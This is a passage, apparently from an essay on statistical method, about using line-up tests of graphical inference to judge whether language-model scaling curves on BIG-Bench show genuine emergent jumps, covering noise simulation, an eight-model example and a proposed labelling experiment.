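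Realistic noise matters just as much. Korting and colleagues used a line-up to check their own simulators, and could not pick out the real graph for eight of the 11. In the other three it was obvious, apparently because the simulated noise had the wrong structure. A real scaling curve could stand out for a similar reason. If the simulation gave every model the same amount of noise, viewers might pick the real plot because its scores near zero were unusually steady, rather than because they saw a break. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories of graphical inference* (2021) warns more generally that it can be hard to define a suitable process for simulating the null plots.

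In the eight-model example (scores of 4, 6, 5, 9, 28, 31, 30 and 35%), how often a viewer picks out the real plot depends heavily on how the other plots are simulated. If they come from a single straight line with normal noise, each has at most a 1.1% chance of an *F* as large as the real plot's. A viewer who always picked the plot with the largest *F* would then choose the real one at least 81% of the time. If they come from the steep sigmoid that fits the scores nearly as well, many will probably look just as abrupt as the real plot, so there is no particular reason to expect it to stand out.

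*Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) reports that the power of a line-up depends on the strength of the pattern and on the viewer's eyesight and skill. A line-up can't make up for missing model sizes. If the null hypothesis allows a rise steep enough to fit between two neighbouring sizes, the simulated plots can show the same jump as the real one.

A variant of the method could at least measure how reliable the published labels are. Researchers could mix real BIG-Bench curves with simulated smooth ones that have the same model sizes and numbers of items, then ask people to label them all by Wei and colleagues' definition without knowing which are real. The share of simulated curves that people label emergent would estimate the false-positive rate of visual inspection. The experiment would require no new language models.
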